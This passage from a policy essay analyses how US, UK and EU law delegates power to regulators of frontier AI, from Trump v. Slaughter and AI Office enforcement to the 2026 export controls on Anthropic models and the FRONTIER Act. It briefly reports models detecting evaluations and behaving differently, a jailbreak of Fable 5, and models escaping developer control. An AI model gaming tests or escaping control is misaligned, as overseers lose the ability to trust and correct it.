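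The U.S. Supreme Court overruled that decision by six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. Roberts reasoned that an agency exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies. He concluded that because the Constitution gives that power to the president, the president must be able to dismiss the people who use it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, arguing that Congress and more than a dozen presidents had built agencies on the old rule, and that the Constitution leaves such choices to them.

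The Court did not decide whether Congress may protect members of the Federal Reserve or judges of specialised courts such as the Tax Court. It also accepted that bodies with no executive power may fall outside the rule. Congress might therefore still be able to protect the members of a board that only investigates AI accidents and publishes its findings, but it almost certainly can't protect those of a commission that licenses models or fines developers.

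An AI regulator is unlikely to share the Federal Reserve's exception. Bomboy's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (2026) explains that in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court ruled that the administration had failed to let a Federal Reserve governor argue her case before dismissing her. Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026) attributes the exception to a long tradition of independent monetary policy. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had joined the majority in *Slaughter*, saw a serious tension between the rulings and asked, according to Talking Points Memo, "How can history support both a categorical rule and a carveout?"

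Multi-member commissions can continue. When the Court has found a clause protecting officials from dismissal unconstitutional, it has usually struck down only that clause and left the agency in place. Having several members may still help expose a bad argument, and the Senate must still confirm new ones. But a president can now dismiss members of the other party and leave their seats empty. When the Court ruled, the FTC had two commissioners, both Republicans. A commission's structure therefore no longer guarantees its independence, which now depends more on practical safeguards such as expert staff and a legal right to data.

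Even those safeguards are weaker than they were. In a separate opinion agreeing with the result, Justice Neil Gorsuch noted that the president had extended White House review of rules to many independent agencies and the administration was reducing job protection for tens of thousands of civil servants. He also warned that Congress had given these agencies broad powers on the assumption that presidents would not control them. The president now holds those powers, which makes coalitional drift easier.

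### Rules written by private bodies

Congress might instead let a private organisation write the rules. The private nondelegation doctrine allows this only if a government agency stays in control. In *Carter Coal* (1936) the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. Congress then let boards of coal companies propose minimum prices, which a government agency could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld that arrangement in 1940.

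The doctrine came up again in *Consumers' Research* because a private company, owned by an association of telephone carriers, helps to calculate the FCC's charge. The Court found that the FCC was in control because it appoints the company's directors, approves its budget and hears appeals from its decisions, and the company may not make policy. The challengers complained that the FCC approved the company's figures almost automatically. The Court held that the test is whether the figures need the FCC's approval, not how often the FCC gives it. Frequent approval might mean that the agency is careless, but it might also mean that the figures are good or that the FCC and the company settle their differences beforehand.

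A supervisor can meet this test on paper while doing very little, and lower courts have sometimes demanded more. In 2020 Congress assigned a private authority to write national safety and anti-doping rules for horse racing, and let the FTC only approve or reject them. A federal appeals court struck this down in 2022 because the FTC could not change the rules. Congress quickly gave the FTC that power. In 2024 the same court accepted the change but objected that the private authority could investigate and punish people without enough government control. Other appeals courts disagreed, and in 2025 the Supreme Court told all of these courts to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*.

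Thomas argues that a private body can restore some of the independence lost in *Slaughter*, because the president cannot dismiss its board. This makes the people who draft the rules more independent, but the rules need approval from an agency whose leaders the president can dismiss, so a hostile president could still block them.

### One power, drafted twice

Suppose Congress founds an AI Safety Commission. A vague grant might read:

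> The Commission may take any measure necessary to make artificial intelligence safe for the public.

An express grant might read:

> The Commission shall define "covered model" by regulation, considering training compute and tested capabilities, and shall review the definition every two years. Developers shall test covered models before release. If tests show that a model would substantially help a person cause mass deaths, the Commission may prohibit its release until the developer has reduced the risk. The Commission may adopt tests proposed by a private body, and may amend them first.

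Three years later, tests written by an industry body show that a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. The developer has spent billions of dollars on the model. The Commission prohibits its release, and the developer sues.

| Limit | Vague grant | Express grant |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligible principle | Uncertain, because the power is huge and the criteria are few | Very likely satisfied |
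| Major questions | The developer can say Congress never clearly authorised bans | Congress named the ban and the reason for it |
| *Loper Bright* | A judge decides what "necessary" and "safe" permit | A judge should accept a reasoned definition of "covered model" |
| Removal | The president can dismiss the commissioners | The same |
| Private rules | Unlawful if the industry's tests bind developers automatically | Lawful if the Commission adopts the tests itself |

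A court might uphold the vague grant by finding enough guidance in the rest of the statute, as the Supreme Court did with "public interest" in 1943. But the Commission could spend years in court before it knew whether it had the power, and developers could release their models in the meantime if a judge suspended the ban.

The express grant protects the powers that legislators thought of but makes it harder to add others later. Suppose the developer never releases the model but uses it inside the company to design stronger ones. The Commission's power covers only "release", and under *Loper Bright* a judge would not defer to the Commission's claim that the word includes internal use. Congress could let the Commission define "release" as well, but a court would still set an outer limit. The Commission could perhaps include a trial with selected customers, but hardly a model that never leaves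 the company's computers. Under the vague grant, it could at least argue that internal use was unsafe.

### Britain and the European Union

No British court can strike down an Act of Parliament for delegating too much power. Parliament can even let ministers amend Acts by regulation, using what lawyers call Henry VIII powers. One example is the 2026 power to bring AI services under the Online Safety Act. Parliament can also protect a regulator's members from dismissal. Ministers can remove Ofcom's members, for example, only on grounds listed in law, such as misconduct.

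British courts control how ministers use these powers. A 2012 Act let ministers remove types of case from the legal aid scheme, which pays for lawyers. They tried to use this power to exclude most people who had not lived lawfully in Britain for a year. The UK Supreme Court ruled unanimously in 2016 that the Act did not let them exclude groups of people. The ruling resembles the American suspicion of finding large powers in general words, but Parliament can reverse it with an ordinary Act, which a government with a majority can usually get passed. The main safeguard is therefore political, and it is weak because the House of Commons almost never rejects regulations. Parliament's limits on ministers' directions to Ofcom matter more because a court can enforce them.

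The European Union's treaties set a stricter rule. EU legislators may let the European Commission, the Union's executive, adopt "delegated acts" that add to or amend only the non-essential parts of a law. The law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of this power. For example, the Commission can use a delegated act to change the AI Act's compute threshold. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block the change within a fixed period or withdraw the power.

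The EU's Court of Justice does not let legislators delegate decisions on essential matters. In 2012 it annulled rules on sea patrols that let border guards stop and search ships, because it considered granting these powers a political choice for legislators. Under the American major questions doctrine, Congress can authorise an agency to make a very important choice if it does so clearly, whereas EU legislators must make essential choices themselves, however clearly they word the law.

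EU agencies outside the Commission face a further limit, which comes from a 1958 case. Meroni, an Italian steel company, had challenged a charge on scrap metal that two private bodies had calculated. The court held that European authorities could delegate clearly defined executive powers that they could supervise, but could not delegate wide discretion over policy. Lawyers now apply the *Meroni* doctrine to public agencies too. The court relaxed it somewhat in 2014, when it let the EU's financial markets agency ban short selling (betting that a share price will fall) in an emergency. The law had set out when the agency could act and what it had to consider. The EU can therefore give an agency strong powers, but it cannot simply instruct the agency to keep AI safe.

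### Are the American limits worth their cost?

Supporters of the American limits argue that elected legislators should make the largest choices, and that vague laws let them avoid blame. Gorsuch adds that delegation is hard to reverse. Congress can grant a power by a simple majority, but a president who likes the power can veto its repeal, and Congress then needs two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto. The law may also be steadier when judges interpret it independently, because agencies then find it harder to reverse their reading repeatedly, as happened with broadband.

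The strongest argument on the other side is that Congress acts slowly. It took Congress 40 years to fix the Toxic Substances Control Act, and waiting that long for a new AI power could be disastrous. Judges also know less than agencies about technical subjects, and the major questions doctrine gives them little guidance on how large a question must be. An agency's loss of a power can be as hard to reverse as a grant of one, because opponents of a new law need only block it.

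The limits on delegation make the most sense when Congress is writing a new statute, since legislators can satisfy them by stating criteria and naming the most drastic powers. They cause more problems later, when the agency faces a situation the text does not cover. *Slaughter* is harder to defend as a source of stability. A president answers to voters for what an agency does, which is an advantage over a commission that nobody can hold responsible. But although courts now stop each new administration from reinterpreting a statute as it likes, the president can replace everyone who decides how to use the discretion that remains.

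## Which bodies already oversee frontier AI, and how firm are their mandates?

Neither Congress nor Parliament has founded anything like the hypothetical AI Safety Commission. Oversight of frontier models falls to an office of the European Commission, a British research institute, a small American testing centre and officials in three American states. In 2026 the White House also began to intervene directly, first by restricting two companies' models and later through a voluntary agreement with six companies.

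| Overseer, December 2026 | What is fixed | What is open | Who may fill it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Developers' duties and maximum fines | Which models count, and how much risk is acceptable | The Commission, outside experts and developers |
| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing in statute | All five parts of the mandate | Ministers |
| US testing centre (CAISSI) | Nothing in a statute of its own | All five parts | The Commerce Department and the White House, within Congress's budget |
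| California | Thresholds, reporting duties and penalties | How safe a developer's plan must be | Developers, unless the legislature steps in |
| New York | Similar thresholds and duties | Details of reporting | A new state office |
| Illinois | Similar duties, plus outside audits | How safe a developer's plan must be | Developers, unless the legislature steps in |
| White House accord | Nothing in statute | What auditors check, and what follows a failure | The six companies and a presidential task force |

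### The European Union's AI Office

The AI Office has the firmest mandate of these bodies. It is part of the European Commission and uses the Commission's legal powers, so the *Meroni* limits on separate agencies do not apply.

Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is only presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer has two weeks to tell the Commission, and may argue that the model poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its abilities and its number of users. For example, it could designate a model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ operations if the model matched larger ones on tests and thousands of businesses relied on it. The Commission must update the threshold by delegated act when it becomes outdated, and the European Parliament and the Council have three months to object, or six if they ask for more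 time.

The standard is much more open. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents, but the Act does not say how much risk may remain. A code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills part of this gap. Under the code, a developer describes levels of risk for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of human control, and decides in advance which it will accept. The company therefore writes part of its own standard, and the AI Office judges whether the result is good enough. Like Ofcom's codes, this one is optional but is the easiest way to show compliance. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, but Meta refused and has to show compliance some other way.

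These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, examine a model, order a developer to reduce a risk and, if necessary, take the model off the European market. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, whereas the 1976 American law that exempted old medical devices set no deadline for them.

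In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as software that ranks job applicants. The proposal did not change the August 2026 date for general-purpose models.

The Office has been enforcing the Act for only four months, which is too short a time to judge it, but its mandate has some visible weaknesses. The Office promotes the European AI industry as well as regulating it, and the Atomic Energy Commission lost the public's confidence because it had a similar pair of duties. The Act also excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it is uncertain whether the Office has authority over a model that a company uses only internally.

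### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of a government department, and its researchers test new models for dangerous abilities, often before release. No Act of Parliament created it. Ministers decide what it studies and how, and they could close it without a vote.

The lack of a statute let the institute start quickly, and its staff can study a new danger without first asking whether the law covers it. It is also better funded than its American counterpart, whose budget ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British one. But the institute can test only what developers agree to show it. A company can legally refuse to share a model, and it can release one despite the institute's findings.

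A legal right to test models would solve only part of this problem. Rost points out that recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and behave differently, and that full access to a model's internals and training records does not prevent this. A statute that allowed the release of any model that passed a set test would therefore protect the public less than it seemed to.

The Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies that make the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, but the government has yet to introduce a bill. Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated in late 2026 that governments should agree on international principles first. A fair argument for this order is that most frontier developers are based abroad. But principles alone would not oblige any company to hand over a model, and international negotiations can take years.

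### An American centre with three names

The American centre's history shows how easily a government can redirect a body that has no statute. Congress did not vote on its creation or on any of the later changes to it. President Biden's administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute, inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to focus on national security and foreign competition. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The last change fits an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced in September.

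The centre has also struggled to keep its leaders. Its director lost the job within days of starting in April 2026, and a replacement resigned after a few months. By August members of Congress were asking why it had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. In October, a White House official said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the president's advisers because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Three senior officials were to report to the White House's science and cybersecurity chiefs. Critics told ABC News that the administration might now alter or suppress findings that the industry disliked, while others hoped the move would bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, and outsiders would struggle to detect interference without published reports.

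H.R. 9363 would give the centre a founding statute. The House Science Committee advanced it on 25 June, along with nine other AI bills (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation, its fourth name. The director would have 180 days to define which AI systems the centre covers, and could update the definition at any time.

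The bill gives the centre no other flexibility. Developers would submit models only if they chose to, the director could publish evaluations but would not have to, and the centre could not make or enforce rules. The bill authorises $20 million a year, double the present figure, and the section that creates the centre would expire after five years. Enacting the bill would make the centre harder to abolish for a while but would add little to its power.

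One clause could even weaken other regulators. It would bar federal, state and local governments from using information a developer gave the centre to regulate that developer's related activities. If a developer shared test results suggesting that its model can help a novice make a dangerous virus, California could not use those results to restrict the model. The clause gives companies a reason to be candid, which a voluntary system needs, but it also stops officials from acting on what the centre's experts learn from those companies.

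### Three state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

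California's law defines a catastrophic risk by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, but it does not say how far a developer must reduce that risk. The state can punish a company for breaking its own plan, but it has much less power over a company that publishes a weak plan and follows it.

By 1 January 2027 and every year after that, California's technology department must review the law's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers, and recommend whether to change them. Only the legislature can change the definitions, and they stay in force if it does nothing. McCray and colleagues found that planned reviews often had no effect, but a yearly report at least makes it harder for legislators to claim they were unaware of a problem.

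New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The amended version gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The office can make rules and recover its costs from large developers. Its specialised staff will be able to fill gaps in the law without waiting for the legislature, though the office has no track record yet. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which also requires outside audits of large developers.

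Congress could override all three laws. Lau and colleagues report that a draft federal bill would suspend state laws on the development of AI models for three years.

### The restrictions of June 2026

The federal government also acted without a statute. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Some officials talked of an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, and the administration reportedly considered mandatory reviews. President Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but postponed it, saying parts of it might endanger America's lead over China (Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*). An earlier draft had asked for 90 days of access to new models before release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive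 order* (2026) reports that the final order asked for about a month.

Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on 2 June. Under it, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. This part of the order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence. Testing what a model can do is a better guide to danger than counting training operations, but because the tests are secret, developers can't be sure whether a model is covered without asking.

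Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to American technology, on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Lau and colleagues, Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, had reportedly told the Treasury Secretary about a "jailbreak" in Fable 5, a way to get round the model's safeguards. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw both models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, arguing that a narrow jailbreak did not justify such a broad step. After the controls came, Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users, so it withdrew both models from the public everywhere.

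White House officials at first wanted a guarantee that nobody could bypass the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models. Security experts thought this might be impossible, and the officials settled for less. On 26 June the Commerce Department restored access to Mythos 5 for about 100 vetted companies, federal agencies and national laboratories, and on 30 June it lifted the controls entirely. By then Anthropic had added a safeguard against the original jailbreak. The Commerce Secretary warned that the department might reconsider if the company broke its commitments.

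The government asked OpenAI, rather than ordering it, to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI had planned to release them to everyone, but on 26 June it gave them only to a small group of vetted organisations. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared the models for a broad launch.

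### The White House accord

The administration finished the voluntary testing framework on 3 August but did not publish it or say what the tests measured (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). In September, 28 groups, from the consumer advocates Public Citizen to the free-market R Street Institute, asked Trump to release it. They accepted that some details might have to stay secret, but warned that sharing the framework only with the largest developers could put smaller ones at a disadvantage and lead to capture (ARI, 2026, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*).

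On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed a separate White House accord. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* describes four layers of protection: technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. The vice president presented the approach as working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

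The accord at first had no dates. In early December the companies agreed on dates with the Super Intelligence Force, a presidential task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026) lists the dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own staff team to watch over the safety of its models |
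| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of its board meet and check compliance |

The White House says the controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This standard is open, and each company will write the internal rules that define it. Stan notes that there is a deadline for hiring auditors but none for the auditors to finish their work. The companies also choose and pay their own auditors, as bond issuers and Gujarat's factories did, and the published deadlines include no safeguard against lenient audits. The accord may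 still help, since a competent auditor inside each company would probably learn things that no government office knows today.

### Licensing without a law

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration created a licensing system without permission from Congress. It concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, but says the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the model can be released to the public. It worries that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model, or hold back one company's model while letting a competitor, perhaps one in which the president or his family has invested, release its own.

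The charge is largely right for June and July. Anthropic declined a request and could no longer sell two models. Two weeks later, OpenAI received a request, complied, and waited for approval. There is less evidence of a permanent system. Two cases within a month may reflect an emergency, and it is hard to know how officials have treated later models because the framework is secret.

The claim that Congress gave no permission is not entirely right, because a 2018 law gives the Commerce Department wide power over technology exports. Its drafters, however, were not thinking of the withdrawal of a chatbot. The law also exempts most export decisions from public comment and the usual court review, so the administration used a power with unusually few procedural checks. A legal technology firm with developers in Canada sued, but the controls lasted only 18 days, which is rarely long enough for a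 court to settle a new question.

The best defence of the administration is that an AI model good at hacking can do harm within days. Congress had passed no law on the subject, and ordinary rule-making would have taken months or years. Officials imposed the controls, obtained a new safeguard and lifted the controls in less than three weeks. The Center for American Progress accepts that acting against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that Congress may need to give presidents temporary power to restrict models. It wants that power to come with public disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president.

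The disagreement is therefore mostly about procedure. The need for speed does not explain the procedure officials used, because they could have restricted the models on 12 June and published their reasons a week later. Their first demand, for safeguards that nobody could ever get round, suggests that they had no workable test ready. Dean Ball, the main author of Trump's 2025 AI plan, who was about to join OpenAI, complained that the government's requirements "change constantly and are always a secret". OpenAI had an interest in the matter, but the administration's changing terms for Anthropic support his complaint.

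Secrecy also makes favouritism harder to rule out. Amazon's chief executive reportedly prompted the action against Anthropic, and Amazon builds its own models. But Amazon is also a large investor in Anthropic, so it had something to lose. The episode does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof for capture. A published test would have let outsiders check whether Fable 5 failed it and whether rival models would have failed too.

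The accord does not solve this problem. A company that has no auditor by 31 December will break its promise without breaking any law. ABC News reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. Officials could call the company, impose new export controls or do nothing, and the published commitments do not specify a response.

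## What would the proposed American regulators of frontier AI fix in law, and what would they leave open?

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would make duties like those in the White House accord legally binding. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to make rules for frontier developers, and it would let the Secretary of Commerce halt a dangerous model.

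LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July and remains there. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it. Some of the July clauses may change, because Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service.

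| Part of the mandate | Fixed in the July bill | Left open | Who fills it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | The kinds of catastrophe, and minimum coverage thresholds | Higher thresholds | Under Secretary |
| Standard | A model's benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk | How to measure either | Under Secretary and private verifiers |
| Powers | Fines, and emergency orders with time limits | What each order restricts | Secretary of Commerce |
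| Procedure | Public comment on rules, hearings and court review | Forms and methods of reporting | Under Secretary |
| Resources | A fee that pays for a register of developers | Everything else | Congress, in later spending laws |

### Which catastrophes count

The bill deals only with "catastrophic risk". A harm counts only if a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must also have done one of three things: given help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escaped the control of its developer or user.

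Only Congress could change this definition. That protects the regulator in court, because a developer could hardly argue under the major questions doctrine that Congress never meant to cover biological weapons. It also means the regulator could not act on a danger that the drafters left out. If a model tricked three million people out of $500 each, the theft would total $1.5 billion, but a judge would have to decide whether three million small frauds are a single incident. Mass persuasion, which Caputo lists among regulators' fears, is not covered unless it leads to one of the listed acts, and the Under Secretary could not add it however strong the evidence became.

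### Weighing benefits against risk

The standard is much more open than the definition. The largest developers must have their precautions assessed against "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means precautions good enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The assessor must consider the probability and size of both.

An invented example shows how much this leaves undecided. Suppose a model is expected to produce benefits worth $20 billion and has a one in 1,000 chance of killing a million people. That is 1,000 expected deaths. If an assessor values each life at $10 million, the expected loss is $10 billion, which is less than the benefits, so the model passes. If the chance is really one in 400, the expected loss rises to $25 billion and the model fails. Nobody can currently tell whether the chance of such an event is one in 1,000 or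 one in 400. The developer will also know the most about the benefits, and it has an incentive to predict large ones.

The test has a second weakness, which would remain even if everyone agreed on the numbers. It compares total benefits with total risk, so a developer that passes doesn't have to take any further precautions, however cheap. In the first case above, a $20 million safeguard that halved the risk would prevent 500 expected deaths, but the test would not require it. The Under Secretary could perhaps require it through the minimum rules for safety plans.

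The Toxic Substances Control Act also made a regulator weigh harms against benefits, and the EPA restricted almost nothing under it for forty years. The FRONTIER Act avoids the worst of that law. It does not require the regulator to find the "least burdensome" measure, a requirement that defeated the asbestos ban, and it lets the Secretary issue an emergency order without weighing benefits. The weighing matters most in ordinary assessments, where the danger is serious but not yet imminent.

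### Three sizes of developer

The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier has all the duties of the one below it.

| Tier | Size over the past 36 months | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any, if it has trained or started training a model above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model it deploys, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
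| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety plan, hire an auditor every year, register, and normally report every three months on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed independent verification organisation |

The top tier contains about five companies, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill. The same commentary had criticized the sponsors' June draft for covering developers by revenue alone, because a lab with plenty of capital and nothing to sell could have trained frontier models without any obligations under the bill. The July bill fixed only part of this problem, though the commentary considers it fixed. A developer must still pass both the spending test and the revenue test to reach a higher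 tier.

A lab could spend $12 billion over three years on a model it uses only to design better models. With no revenue, it would be an ordinary frontier developer, and because it never deployed the model, it would never have to publish a report on it. It would have to report a critical safety incident, and the Secretary could order it to stop. But it would need no safety plan, auditor or verifier, and it would not have to send the quarterly reports on internal use, from which the government would learn more about this kind of lab than about any other.

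The topics that a safety plan must cover do not expressly include keeping a model from getting out of its test environment. They do include securing the model's weights (the internal numbers that make it work) against unauthorised modification or transfer, but this mainly protects the weights from thieves. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic co-sponsor, wanted to add language on containment after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. The Under Secretary could probably add a containment requirement by rule, since the bill sets only the minimum that the rules for safety plans must address.

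### A threshold that can only rise

The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending by regulation, but not lower them. This is odd, because the bill's instructions for setting the thresholds could justify a change in either direction. The Under Secretary must set each threshold to cover the developers who pose catastrophic risk and exclude the others, taking account of factors including "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency".

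Those two kinds of efficiency have different effects. Better hardware makes computation cheaper, so more developers cross 10²⁶ operations, including some whose models may be harmless by then. That is a reason to raise the threshold. Better algorithms let a developer get the same abilities from less computation, which is a reason to lower it. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year, then after two years a developer can match a 10²⁶ model with

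10²⁶ ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations

This is about a ninth of the threshold. The rate of improvement is hard to measure. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated from language models released up to 2023 that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, close to a threefold gain each year. Their estimates ranged from five to 14 months. After two years, the matching model would need about 3 × 10²⁵ operations at the slow end and less than 4 × 10²⁴ at the fast end, both below the threshold.

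The developer of that model would have no duties under the bill. The Secretary also could not issue an emergency order against the model, because emergency orders apply only to frontier models, which the bill defines by the compute threshold. So if regulators discovered in 2028 that models trained with 10²⁶ operations could guide a novice through making a virus, they could stop the first models with this ability but not those that had since matched them with less compute.

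The bill allows for some changes in how developers build models by counting the computation used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (later stages of training that adjust a finished model). A narrower definition might have missed this computation. The bill leaves out the computation a model performs while answering.

Congress could reasonably let the regulator raise the threshold for coverage but not lower it. It may fear that a new office will extend its reach to start-ups and university laboratories, and this limit would prevent that. If models at today's threshold turn out to be fairly harmless, raising it also saves everyone effort. But the limit assumes that danger is found only at the frontier, when dangerous abilities remain dangerous as they get cheaper and more people can afford them.

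The clause also gives developers a political advantage. At least once every two years, the Under Secretary must consider whether "an increase is warranted" and publish the answer. Developers can lobby for an increase at every review, while people who think the threshold has become too high can only ask for it to stay the same. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* also criticises the clause. A court could not interpret the clause to allow a reduction, since no reading of "increase" includes one. The European Commission, by contrast, can designate a model that falls below the AI Act's threshold.

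### Verifiers chosen by the companies

The verification clauses are the most carefully designed part of the bill and the most exposed to capture. A private body that wants a licence to verify must give the Under Secretary a plan of the tests and methods it will use, and show that it is independent of the AI industry. Each very large developer then hires a licensed verifier and gives it access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs. The verifier must report at least every six months on whether the developer's precautions are good enough.

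Several details guard against familiar failures.

| Clause | Earlier failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| The verifier sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time | Companies that soften bad news before a regulator sees it |
| The verifier must describe any material limit on its access | The FAA's ignorance of the final version of MCAS |
| The Under Secretary can demand another assessment to check the first one | Gujarat's unchecked pollution audits |
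| A verifier must lose its licence if technology makes its methods obsolete | Tests that remain in force after they stop working |

The last of these is unusual because it makes keeping up with technology a condition of staying in business, which is more than the law required of the EPA or the FDA. It could be valuable if models keep getting better at detecting tests. But someone in the Under Secretary's office has to notice that a method is obsolete, and an expert able to do that could earn far more at a developer.

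But the developer chooses the verifier, just as bond issuers choose their rating agency. Fathom, an organisation that supports the bill, looks forward to a competitive marketplace of verifiers. Competition could improve the tests, but the market would have only about five customers, so a verifier that lost one could lose much of its income. The bill leaves most of the remedy to the Under Secretary, who must write conflict-of-interest rules. It also requires the GAO to report each year on whether the verifiers are independent.

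If a model that a verifier had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the verifier only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. Defenders of such immunity usually argue that no firm would risk assessing these models without it, and for a catastrophe of this size they may be right. But the immunity would leave the threat of losing their licence as verifiers' main financial reason to be strict.

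The bill is weakest on what happens after a bad report. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do about the verifier's recommendations, and the verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. The bill fines developers who refuse access or fail to reply, but it does not plainly require them to carry out the recommendations. The Under Secretary's rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might create that duty, but a developer could argue in court that the phrase applies only to verifiers.

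If the danger is imminent, the verifier must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. A danger that is serious but not imminent could therefore produce a series of critical reports without forcing the developer to act. The developer must post a summary and a redacted copy of each report within 30 days, which would help because investors and customers may react even when the government can't.

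### Emergency orders

The Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Because the bill names internal use, this power would reach models that a developer uses but never releases. An order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order by making a smaller copy.

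| | Provisional order | Final order |
|---|---|---|
| What the Secretary needs | A preliminary judgement | A written finding with facts and reasons |
| Longest duration | 45 days | 90 days, renewable with a new finding each time |
| Hearing inside the department | Yes, if the developer asks within 10 days | Already held, or the developer did not ask |
| Review by a court | Constitutional claims only | Yes, in the federal district court in Washington |
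| Publication | Only when the Secretary rescinds it | Yes, with redactions |

A developer that disobeyed would face a fine of up to $10 million for each day of the violation, and individuals who wilfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years.

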